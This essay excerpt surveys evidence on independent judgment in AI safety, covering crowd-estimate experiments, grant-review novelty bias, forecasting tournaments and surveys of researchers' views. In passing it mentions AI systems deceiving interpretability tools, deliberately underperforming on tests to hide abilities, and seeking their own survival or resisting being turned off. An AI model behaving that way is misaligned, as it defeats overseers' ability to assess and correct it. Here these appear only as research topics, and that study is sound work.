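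To support Leventov, a commenter on his post cited a calculator from Rethink Priorities, a research organization. By default, the calculator puts the chance that a large project to reduce the risk from misaligned AI has no effect at 97.3 percent. If there is an effect, it has a 70 percent chance of being good and a 30 percent chance of being bad, with the harm 30 percent as large as the benefit would have been. Out of 1,000 such projects, about 19 would help and 8 would do harm, but the total benefit would be nearly eight times the total harm, so the projects are worth doing on average. With extra weight on avoiding bad outcomes, however, nearly all the calculator's estimates became negative. The commenter didn't trust the exact figures, which are placeholders that users can change, and concluded only that people should work harder to find out whether a project is likely to help or harm.

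Leventov also doubts that the field needs more bets of every kind. He disagrees with defending independent research on the grounds that it increases the number of directions people explore, if that means each researcher inventing a personal framework. He prefers that people apply several theories to the same problem together, which might catch errors that a lone theorist would miss. But this works only if somebody has already developed the theories worth combining, and a donor looking for blind spots may have to fund a few strange ones first.

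## Experiments and forecasting tournaments on independent judgment

Psychologists have tested what happens when people see each other's answers. Other researchers have tested how grant reviewers treat unusual ideas, and have scored forecasts about AI.

### Seeing other people's estimates

The average of many guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses, because some people guess too high and others too low. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether this still holds when people see each other's guesses. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student gave five estimates for each question. For two questions the students worked alone, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they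 saw everyone's estimates. Students earned money for being close to the truth and nothing for agreeing.

When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged, but their groups did not become significantly more accurate. The true answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. The students nevertheless became more confident.

Suppose the true answer is 100 and four people guess 60, 80, 130 and 150. Their average is 105. If they all see that average and adopt it, the group's average is still 105 and each person is much closer to the truth. But an outsider who asks all four now hears 105 four times and can't tell how unsure they were.

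This follows because, for any set of guesses, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the individuals minus the variance of their guesses. In the example, that is 1,350 − 1,325 = 25 before they see the average and 25 − 0 = 25 afterward. If a group converges and its average gets no worse, its members must have become more accurate on average. A later reanalysis of the Zurich data found that they had. So the students benefited from learning about each other's guesses, but anyone consulting the group lost information about how much its members had originally disagreed.

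Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, ran a larger experiment with 1,360 people in groups of 40. The participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal, the candies in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats. In the decentralized groups, each person saw the average guess of four others. In the centralized groups, one person saw the average guess of the other 39, who saw only that person's guess. People in the control groups saw no one else's guesses. Everyone could revise their guess twice.

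The table gives the error of each group's average, measured in standard deviations of the first guesses.

| Group | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Decentralized | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Centralized, when the central person's guess pulled toward the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Centralized, when it pulled away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

The decentralized groups reduced their error by about 11 percent, and the average error of their members fell more, from 0.99 to 0.76. They improved because people whose first guesses were further off tended to revise more, which gave the better guessers more influence. In the centralized groups, the result depended on one person. Choosing a better person would have been difficult, because accuracy on one question barely predicted accuracy on another. Expertise in AI safety probably carries over between questions more than that,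 but a field that takes its strategy from one famous thinker also depends on that one person's accuracy.

Lorenz's groups were also decentralized, since all members had the same information and equal standing, so the shape of the network can't explain why only the later experiment found a gain. Becker (2018), in a dissertation, argues that Lorenz's experiment was too small to detect an improvement of the likely size.

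Whether moving toward the average improves a guess also depends on the starting guesses. When the Zurich students estimated Switzerland's population density, which was 184 people per square kilometer, the median guess was 130, but a few enormous guesses pulled the average up to 2,644. A student who started at 130 and moved slightly toward that average would get closer to the truth by luck, but one who moved halfway would end up at 1,387.

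*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed four experiments with 2,885 participants. When the first guesses included a few wild ones, groups did better if some members had more influence than others, because an influential person picked at random is unlikely to be the one with the wild guess. When the guesses were spread evenly, equal influence worked better. So whether people should confer depends partly on the question, and someone who knows only that a group conferred can't tell whether its answer improved.

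### Copying in a search

Becker points out that two poor estimates often combine into a good one, but two poor solutions to a problem don't. Choosing a research approach is more like searching for a solution than making an estimate, so people usually can't average research plans.

In *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran 256 online games, each with 16 players searching a hidden landscape for the most valuable spot. Players could see where a few others had looked and what they had earned. Good finds could spread quickly in some groups but had to pass through many people in others.

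Mason and Watts found that the fast networks did better, even on a landscape that should have favored the slow ones. Earlier simulations of such searches, like Zollman's of doctors, had suggested that slow networks would do better on hard problems. Mason and Watts also found that groups that shared information did better on average than people searching alone.

How people copy may explain the conflict. *What Makes Groups Successful?* (2016), from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes simulations in which fast networks worked better when people adopted the solution most of their contacts used, and slow networks worked better when people copied the best performer. Copying the best performer in a fast network can lead everyone to the same solution at once. *Copy or collaborate?* (2025) presents another model, in which groups whose members only copied often did worse than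 people working alone. Well-connected groups did best when members mainly combined their different perspectives to find new solutions. If this model applies to AI safety researchers, it matters whether they use a forum to adopt each other's agendas or to work out better ones.

Mason and Watts's players also had an advantage over AI safety researchers, because they could see what each spot had earned. A newcomer to AI safety mostly sees which approaches are popular. Watts had tested how well popularity indicates quality in an earlier experiment with Matthew Salganik and Peter Dodds, published in 2006. More than 14,000 people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Some people saw no download counts. The others were split into eight separate "worlds" and saw only how often people in their own world had downloaded each song.

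The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but most songs could end up almost anywhere. One song ranked 26th of 48 among people who saw no download counts, but came first in one group that saw them and 40th in another. If research agendas spread like songs, their popularity is some evidence of which are very good or very bad, but little evidence about the rest. Researchers read the arguments, so they may judge more independently than people browsing music, but they wait much longer to learn whether they chose well.

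### How reviewers score novel proposals

A donor looking for neglected approaches needs to know whether reviewers mark down ideas for being unusual. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested this during a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 reviewers 15 of the 150 proposals, all for research on a group of related diseases. The reviewers rated likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written the proposals or what other reviewers thought.

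The researchers measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in some 21 million earlier articles. The keywords were the standard ones that librarians use to index medical papers. Before adjustments, the most novel proposals scored only about 0.25 points lower than the least novel, a difference that chance could explain. After the researchers adjusted for the topic, the applicant's publications and citations, and features such as the number of references, the difference grew to 2.67 points. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals. Among the more conventional ones, a little extra novelty raised the score.

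A penalty of 2.67 points could easily keep a proposal from being funded, but the evidence for it is weaker than such a precise figure might imply. The estimate comes from 689 scores, which means roughly 50 proposals at about 14 reviewers each, and the researchers adjusted for many variables, including individual keywords. The penalty remained when they added more controls. But they couldn't assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that highly novel proposals may really have had worse prospects, so the scores alone can't show whether the reviewers were biased or right.

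The researchers did assign reviewers at random, so they have better evidence about the effect of expertise. Reviewers who had never published on the diseases gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had. Reviewers whose work was furthest from a proposal also scored it about a point higher than those whose work was closest. The researchers think specialists notice more flaws. Using the closest specialists' scores instead of the average would have moved a typical proposal by about 32 places in the ranking of 150.

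An AI safety funder could rate an unfamiliar approach too high or too low, depending on who reviews it. If specialists judge the interpretability proposals while generalists judge the unfamiliar approach, it may look better only because its reviewers don't know its weaknesses. If the same reviewers judge everything, they may be hardest on the proposals that differ most from what they know. The funder could ask a few specialists and a few outsiders to score every proposal, then look at their reasons wherever the two groups disagree.

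### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts on these subjects, and the others were "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting near-term events. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the organizers rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked alone first, then in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally they read another team's arguments.

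Months of discussion did little to reduce the two groups' disagreement about AI. The median AI expert gave about a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 percent. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but by mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025).

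Four of the questions were about AI milestones. Three were about scores on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (a reading test with long passages), and the fourth was about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The table shows the average probability that each group assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
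|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups had thought this very unlikely, but the experts gave it 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Based on that question alone, someone who had trusted the groups equally should now favor the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes the outcomes were independent. Language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, which affected all four outcomes, so the evidence favors the experts by much less than 65 to 1.

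The experts may also have been more optimistic about technology in general. They expected more progress on climate technology than the superforecasters did, too, and that optimism made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had predicted $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules.

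The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecast by about one standard deviation. This is good evidence for combining opinions on questions like these, although a median can't correct an error that nearly everyone makes in the same direction. The median was still no more accurate than the rule that extended the trend.

The institute compared each person's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions with their estimates of the long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the others. People deciding whose view of AI risk to adopt therefore can't choose between the 3 percent and 0.4 percent estimates by checking who has been more accurate so far.

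The superforecasters have since become more optimistic about at least one AI ability. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat a benchmark based on superforecasters' accuracy by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses, or they may know better than others how much of their work a machine could do.

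### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers have a longer record than the tournament. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. They also estimated when AI would reach particular milestones, and some of those dates have passed.

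The researchers expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90. They also expected AI to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals in about 2059. By 2026 AI systems had settled mathematical questions that had been open for decades. The researchers did not expect AI to write an essay good enough to earn a high grade in a high-school history class until 2026, but chatbots could do this by 2023.

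The researchers also expected some advances too early. They predicted that robots would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by about 2022, but robots couldn't. They also predicted that AI would beat the best human players at new levels of the video game *Angry Birds* by 2019, but people were still winning that year. The researchers underestimated progress in language and mathematics much more than in other areas.

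Their answers also depended heavily on the wording. When Grace's team asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, the median answer was 122 years instead of 45. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the answers should have been close. Researchers in Asia expected machines to surpass people at every task in 30 years and those in North America in 74, which suggests that respondents relied on local opinion or temperament as well as shared evidence.

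In 2023 the team surveyed 2,778 researchers, who gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047. In a similar survey one year earlier, the date was 2060. Language models had improved a great deal that year. Anyone who models the consensus from a survey should therefore check its date, because expert forecasts can shift by more than a decade in a year.

Professional forecasters missed the same change. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from people competing for prize money. They expected the best score on the MATH problems to reach about 13 percent by June 2022, but it reached 50 percent. The participants in the 2022 tournament could have known about this failure, and they still underestimated progress over the next three years.

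These errors matter when choosing what to research. A student who deferred to the largest available group of experts in 2016 and accepted the 45-year figure could reasonably have begun a thirty-year program of theoretical work. That student might now have far less time than planned.

### People who departed from the consensus

Some people expected faster progress than the survey respondents did. In early 2022 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, recorded a disagreement about how likely AI was to be capable of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at at least 16 percent, and Christiano at about 8 percent. Yudkowsky therefore did better than Christiano, the tournament's experts and the superforecasters, although he too thought it unlikely.

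The result favors Yudkowsky over Christiano by 2 to 1. If AI had failed, the result would have favored Christiano by 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. Either way, the evidence is modest, and their larger disagreement was about whether AI would improve in sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky expected, or more smoothly, as Christiano did. The date fits Yudkowsky's forecast better, but Google DeepMind's system had already come within a point of gold in 2024, and that steady progress looks more like what Christiano expected. The result also has to be weighed alongside the failed predictions about nanotechnology and a small team's AI that Garfinkel collected.

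In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would match human intelligence by 2029, decades before most researchers expected it. That date no longer seems far-fetched, but many of his other predictions failed. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, recruited volunteers to score 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and they judged more than half to be plainly false and only about a quarter to be at least weakly true. Kurzweil may have been right about the trend in computing but wrong about most of its consequences.

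Geoffrey Hinton kept working on neural networks when few others did, and he turned out to be right. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later, hospitals still had plenty of work for radiologists. Hinton knew much more about image recognition than about radiologists' daily work.

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published a story about how AI might develop through 2026. He correctly expected language models to become popular assistants and commercial products. He also expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet into separate ideological territories, which has not happened to the extent he described. In 2025 he and several coauthors published a more detailed scenario, *AI 2027*. When they graded its first predictions in early 2026, they found that AI had progressed at roughly two-thirds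 of the speed they had forecast. They were still closer than someone who used the 2047 survey date as a guide to the next few years.

These people are famous partly because some of their unusual predictions came true. Nobody appears to have scored the predictions of a complete set of early dissenters, including the forgotten ones, so these cases can't show how often dissenters are right.

### Choosing forecasters after the fact

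Suppose 1,000 people each make three bold yes-or-no predictions about AI. Twenty of them have real insight and are right 80 percent of the time, while the other 980 are guessing. On average, about 10 of the insightful people and 122 of the guessers will get all three right. Someone who defers to a person with a perfect record therefore has only about an 8 percent chance of having chosen one with real insight.

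With ten predictions instead of three, about two insightful people and one guesser would have perfect records, so someone with a perfect record would have about a 69 percent chance of being insightful. But few people have made ten bold predictions about AI that can already be checked, and the predictions they have made often depend on the same thing, such as how fast language models improve. Someone who always expects rapid progress will look brilliant after a few fast years, even without any special insight.

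Scoring probabilities takes even more questions. A judge would need about a hundred independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 70 percent predictions come true 70 percent of the time from one whose 70 percent predictions come true only 60 percent of the time. The tournament had only 38 questions, too few to separate forecasters of nearly equal skill.

Even a long and accurate record would show only that someone is good at predicting AI. Choosing research instead requires predicting how much a particular project would reduce the risk. Nobody sees what would have happened without a project that went ahead, or learns whether one that reviewers rejected would have worked.

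Researchers can test their judgment on narrower questions. Before an experiment, each member of a group could privately write down a prediction, with reasons, about whether a new method for detecting deception will still work on the next generation of models. The group could then compare answers, discuss them and record a second set. Within a year or two, they would know whether discussion had improved their predictions and whether the members who disagreed with everyone else had noticed something the others missed.

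## Surveys of what AI safety researchers believe and think others believe

Anyone who wants to work on what the field has missed must first find out what its researchers believe. Most people learn this from forum posts, conferences and colleagues, so they hear more from researchers who write and talk a lot. Several organizations have run surveys that could replace these impressions with numbers.

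### Researchers predicting their colleagues

In 2024 AE Studio, a consultancy that promotes neglected approaches, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. The researchers rated statements on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree. They later rated the same statements as they predicted the alignment community as a whole would.

AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that alignment researchers accurately predicted how their colleagues ranked different kinds of work, but misjudged several of the group's other beliefs. The researchers were most hopeful about interpretability and evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do and tend to do. After those, they ranked practical methods such as removing deception from today's models, then plans to have AI solve alignment, and finally theoretical work.

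| Subject | What respondents tended to think | What they predicted the community would think |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Not expected | Expected |
| Safety research and research that makes AI more capable | Compatible | In conflict |
| Whether alignment should draw on more disciplines | In favor (over 55% agreed) | Lukewarm |
| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Not pessimistic | Pessimistic |

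AE Studio compares these errors to the false-consensus effect, in which people overestimate how many others share their views. But the people surveyed wrongly thought that most others disagreed with them, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. It can keep a group quiet about an opinion that most of its members hold.

Researchers can probably predict which topics are popular because they see them in job advertisements, fellowship lists and new papers. They have fewer chances to learn when their colleagues privately expect AGI, and people who expect it very soon have more reason to write about it. If AE Studio's figures were right, most researchers in 2024 did not expect AGI by 2029. Someone who relied on the field's general impression of its members' views might have concluded that everyone was preparing for AGI by then and that slower research was therefore neglected.

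Most respondents also doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI or that it covered the plausible approaches well. AE Studio thinks this strengthens the case for neglected approaches, though it acknowledged being excited about them. It released the anonymized data and analysis code so that anyone could check its interpretation.

The answers only partly support AE Studio's conclusion. A researcher who thinks the field is behind might want new approaches, but might instead want more time or more people working on the existing ones. More than 60 percent of the respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio expected its own neglected approaches to count as theoretical work, which the respondents rated lowest. The respondents' agreement that something was missing doesn't show that they favored any particular approach.

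### Who answered AE Studio's survey

AE Studio found nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. It gave $40 to charity for each eligible person who finished the survey. Most of the alignment respondents were under 30, and about 60 percent had been in the field for less than two years, though 18 percent said they led or helped lead an alignment organization.

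One reader had started the survey but gave up because it was long and the questions seemed poor. They suspected that busy, senior people had done the same, and that the remaining "alignment researchers" and "organization leaders" were not the people most readers would picture. AE Studio replied that about 80 percent of the sample had funding for their work and about 75 percent had been doing it for more than a year. It also listed respondents' employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. But an organization needed only one respondent to be listed, so we can't tell from the list how many people at each took the survey.

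Another respondent, who wasn't sure they counted as an alignment researcher, heard about the survey in the Slack workspace of AI Safety Camp, a training program that was short of money at the time, and filled it out mainly for the donation. AI Safety Camp received 37 of the 93 donations that the alignment respondents directed, although only 7 respondents said they were involved with it. The same person found in the public data that about 55 percent of respondents who had published a paper supported a pause or slowdown, compared with about 75 percent of those who hadn't. AE Studio said its main results held up when it filtered the sample in similar ways.

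Doubts about the sample also affect the finding that researchers misjudge each other. People predicting the alignment community's views may have pictured the senior researchers whose posts they read. If mostly junior people took the survey, the predictions could have matched the community's views even though they didn't match the sample's.

Something similar may have happened in a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists. They rated global health and animal welfare as more promising than reducing the risk from AI, but predicted that the community would put AI first. They expected an average rating of 4.43 out of 5 for AI and other existential risks, but the actual average was 3.84. AE Studio announced that effective altruists had "lukewarm views about longtermism," the idea that people should give great weight to the distant future.

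A researcher at Rethink Priorities, which runs larger surveys of effective altruists, disputed this. In its data, people who worked at effective altruist organizations (more than 500) and people doing direct work (about 800) ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. The less involved people were, the more they favored work on global poverty. The researcher thought the community was divided, and that its most active members favored the side AE Studio had found weak support for.

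AE Studio answered that it had asked a different question. Its respondents rated how promising each cause was, and a person can call every cause promising, while Rethink Priorities asked which causes should come first. AE Studio also argued that its sample was almost entirely active people, since it had required more than five hours of work a week. That can't explain the difference, because Rethink Priorities' figures for active people showed the same pattern. AE Studio eventually changed its heading to say that effective altruists were "not collectively aligned" on the subject.

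During this exchange, AE Studio conceded that its respondents' predictions were closer to Rethink Priorities' earlier results than their own opinions were. The simplest explanation is that the respondents knew their community fairly well and AE Studio had surveyed an unusual part of it. Nobody has run a larger survey of alignment researchers that could test whether the same is true of them, so the mispredictions in the table are plausible but unconfirmed.

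### What leaders wanted more of in 2026

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed invitees to this small meeting for leaders in reducing threats to humanity's survival. Fifty-nine attendees agreed to have their answers published. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, but individual answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent.

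The organizers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median attendee gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. Only 22 percent of attendees gave it at least an even chance by 2030, and 73 percent by 2035, which fits Benson-Tilsen's impression that most people in the field expect AGI within a decade.

The organizers also asked whether the community should put more or fewer resources into several areas, scoring answers from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, in which a person or group uses AI to seize lasting power, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 attendees wanted more work on it. Making the future better, assuming humanity survives, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, the risk that drew many people to the field, scored −0.14.

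The negative score reflects how attendees wanted to change the current allocation, so someone who considered misaligned AI the greatest danger could still answer "less" if they thought it already had too large a share. The score is also so close to zero that the average would have been neutral if about eight people had answered one step higher. Attendees who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more work on misaligned AI, while the others leaned toward less. A newcomer who expects AGI soon would therefore learn more from the first group's answers than from the overall average.

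Attendees could choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. They favored advocacy, policy and governance, advocacy aimed at companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15 percent, or about nine people, chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14 options. Because each person had only three choices, some of the other 85 percent may also have thought technical research needed more resources.

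### An echo chamber or a fair sample

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected to how the organizers presented these results. He said they had invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and then announced that the field's leaders agreed. Several widely read memos had argued for paying more attention to AI-enabled human takeover. Kulveit guessed that this circle accounted for about 30 percent of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. He also found the resource question confusing, because some people might have asked for more of everything while others assumed a fixed budget in which every increase required a cut.

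One of the organizers replied that they had highlighted some memos at the start but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. Memos on the dangers of AI that obeys its owners rose to the top, and some of the highlighted ones did not. The organizer thought many attendees had probably answered before they saw the memos or the full agenda, and had formed their views long before that. The organizer conceded that the attendees leaned toward certain beliefs but considered this selection fair for an event about existential risk.

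The reply is a good answer to the charge that the memos swayed the vote, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who attended, since votes by the same attendees can't show what other people would have said. Ngo thought the organizer had missed this point. He named several groups that also care about existential risk but don't fit the circle Kulveit described: people around MIRI, people around the campaign group PauseAI, academic machine-learning researchers, Anthropic, and a loose group studying the social and political side of AI, in which he included Kulveit and himself. An attendee estimated that about two and a half of these five had decent representation.

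Suppose the circle at the Summit makes up 30 percent of the field. If 73 percent of that circle wants more work on AI-enabled human takeover, those supporters are 22 percent of the field. The other 70 percent of the field could all disagree or all agree, so total support could be anywhere from 22 to 92 percent. The real figure is probably far from both extremes, but surveying more people from the same circle would barely narrow the range.

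Ngo also objected that each group has only a few real intellectual leaders, and that even a perfectly balanced meeting as large as the Summit would mix their answers with those of many other people. He proposed checking whether the organizers had invited the sharpest critics of the prevailing view from each group, such as Yudkowsky from MIRI, and guessed that the Summit would get a middling score.

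People who model the consensus to predict where money and staff will go next should survey those who control them, and the Summit may be a good place to do so even if it is an echo chamber. People looking for ideas that the field has wrongly dismissed would do better to follow Ngo's advice and talk to the critics.

An earlier study, *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and found them more divided than an outsider might expect. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Many criticized MIRI, but this study also had nobody from MIRI available to respond. One interviewee, Evan Hubinger, defended MIRI's early emphasis on theory, saying that researchers at the time had no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

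The interviewer asked people to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. Eight of the 17 complained that the field was too insular, and four that its members didn't think enough for themselves. These are minimum counts because not every subject came up in every conversation, so the other 13 may well have agreed about independent thinking. Anyone who models consensus by counting opinions should still take the four seriously, because if they are right, the opinions being counted are not independent.

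### A panel and a crowd

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, also tried to map opinion. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward wrote in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (June 2026) that people they talked to had very different ideas of where the community stood. They posted a second set of polls in July and compared the public's answers with those of a panel. CaML had announced 15 panelists, but its final report lists 14.

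CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports the views of a panel, whose members answered privately, and of the public, who cast 1,444 votes on 15 statements on the Effective Altruism Forum, or about 96 on each. It averages answers on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). The panel and the public disagreed most about "s-risks" (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale). On the claim that work on s-risks is now more valuable at the margin than work on existential risks, the panel averaged +1.2 and the public −1.2.

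The panel's makeup may explain why its answers suggest that the experts had spotted a gap. The commenter Howie Lempel noted that about five of the 14 panelists mainly studied animal welfare or the possible sentience of AI, another focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more had a similar emphasis. He wrote that nobody would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on these subjects. CaML agreed and promised to make this clearer. It added that readers of the Effective Altruism Forum were also an unusual group, although it had advertised the polls elsewhere.

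Ambiguous wording also made some answers hard to interpret. Voters split more widely on whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering than on any other statement. CaML concluded from the comments that voters judged neglect by different standards. Those who agreed tended to compare the attention the subject gets with how much suffering is at stake, while those who disagreed tended to compare it with how much most people care. Two voters could therefore agree on how much attention the subject gets and still give opposite answers. Anyone using a survey to find neglected approaches should check what respondents were comparing them with.

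Vasco, a reader, declined to vote because his answers could have ranged from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. He suggested making each question precise enough for a forecasting website. CaML replied that more precise questions might be less accessible. One voter had to change an answer substantially after learning from a comment what the question meant.

In one of the more clearly worded polls, 84% of the public thought that deceptive AIs would be able to hide from mechanistic interpretability tools, but the panel averaged only +0.4. One panelist thought this would happen only under strong training pressure or if the AI had a lot of control over training. A reason like this is more useful to a newcomer than the average because it describes a condition that experiments could test.

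### AI researchers outside the field

The consensus changes again when a survey includes AI researchers who don't work on safety. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and only 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship in Cambridge where Field did the study.

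Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Advocates could cite the first figure as proof of a consensus, and skeptics could cite the second.

Field found that answers clustered around two views of AI, as a tool that people control and as an agent that they might not control. On a five-point scale, safety researchers' agreement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI averaged 1.29, compared with 2.93 for academics. Safety researchers agreed more that existing methods could produce AGI, averaging 3.57 compared with 2.40.

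Many of the experts didn't know the safety literature. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. The experts who knew such terms were more worried, so Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement.

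The evidence that learning about AI safety arguments makes people more worried is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, and accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. People who were already worried may also have been more likely to look up the literature. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, including some well-known warnings, their opinions barely changed.

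For someone modeling consensus, Field's survey is most useful as a warning about who counts as an "expert." Surveys of AI researchers in general mix academics who rejected an argument after studying it with those who have never come across it, unless they also ask which ideas respondents know, as Field's did.

### Ranking 105 research areas

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) tried to produce the ranked list of funding priorities that donors often want. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas, and 53 responded. Respondents answered two questions about each area they knew, on a scale from 1 to 5: how much solving its main problems would reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring measurable progress. An area's "promise" score was the product of its two average ratings.

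Research on predicting which new abilities AI will gain as developers make it larger scored highest, at 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). Many of the next-highest areas were tests for dangerous abilities, and theory of machine learning ranked near the bottom. But only three people rated the importance of the top area. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, it would have ranked third, and an answer of 3 would have put it sixth. O'Brien and colleagues left out 29 areas that had too few ratings to score.

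The method also favors areas with enthusiastic specialists. The researchers mainly invited people who had written key papers on the listed areas, and encouraged them to rate only the areas they knew. An area's score therefore came largely from people who had chosen to work on it, and because the survey was anonymous, nobody can check how much that raised the scores. In the grant competition at an American medical school, specialists were harsher than outsiders, but they were judging other people's proposals, not the importance of their own subject.

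Some results are more reliable than the overall ranking. For example, sixteen people rated work on uncovering abilities that AI systems hide, such as by deliberately underperforming on tests, and gave it 4.38 for importance and 4.25 for tractability. The ranking also depends partly on the budget of $10 million over two years. Several areas, including securing the AI supply chain and eliciting a model's knowledge, scored well on importance but poorly on what that budget could achieve. A donor with more money and time could reasonably reverse some of the rankings.

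*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) was developed through rounds of feedback, without ratings. The organizers drew proposals from existing reports, sent a draft to a steering committee and everyone at a conference, and revised it several times "to synthesise points of broad consensus." The participants included dozens of researchers from universities and AI companies, and the committee included Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The resulting document is a good guide to what such people can agree on but a poor source of unusual ideas, because a proposal that only two participants understand is unlikely to remain after the revisions.

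### How the sample decides the consensus

The surveys give quite different impressions of what the field wants.

| Who answered | Number | What they favored |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety*, 2023–24 | 17 | Interpretability, evaluations, governance research |
| AE Studio's alignment respondents, 2024 | About 125 | Interpretability, evaluations |
| O'Brien and colleagues' specialists, 2024–25 | 53 | Forecasting and testing dangerous abilities |
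| Summit attendees, 2026 | 59 | Preventing AI-enabled human takeover; advocacy and policy |
| CaML's panel, 2026 | 14 | More work on s-risks |

Opinions may have changed between 2023 and 2026, but the survey questions also differed, which could explain the different results even if opinions stayed the same. AE Studio asked which technical approaches were promising, while the Summit's organizers asked what should grow. O'Brien and colleagues listed only technical areas, so respondents couldn't choose advocacy.

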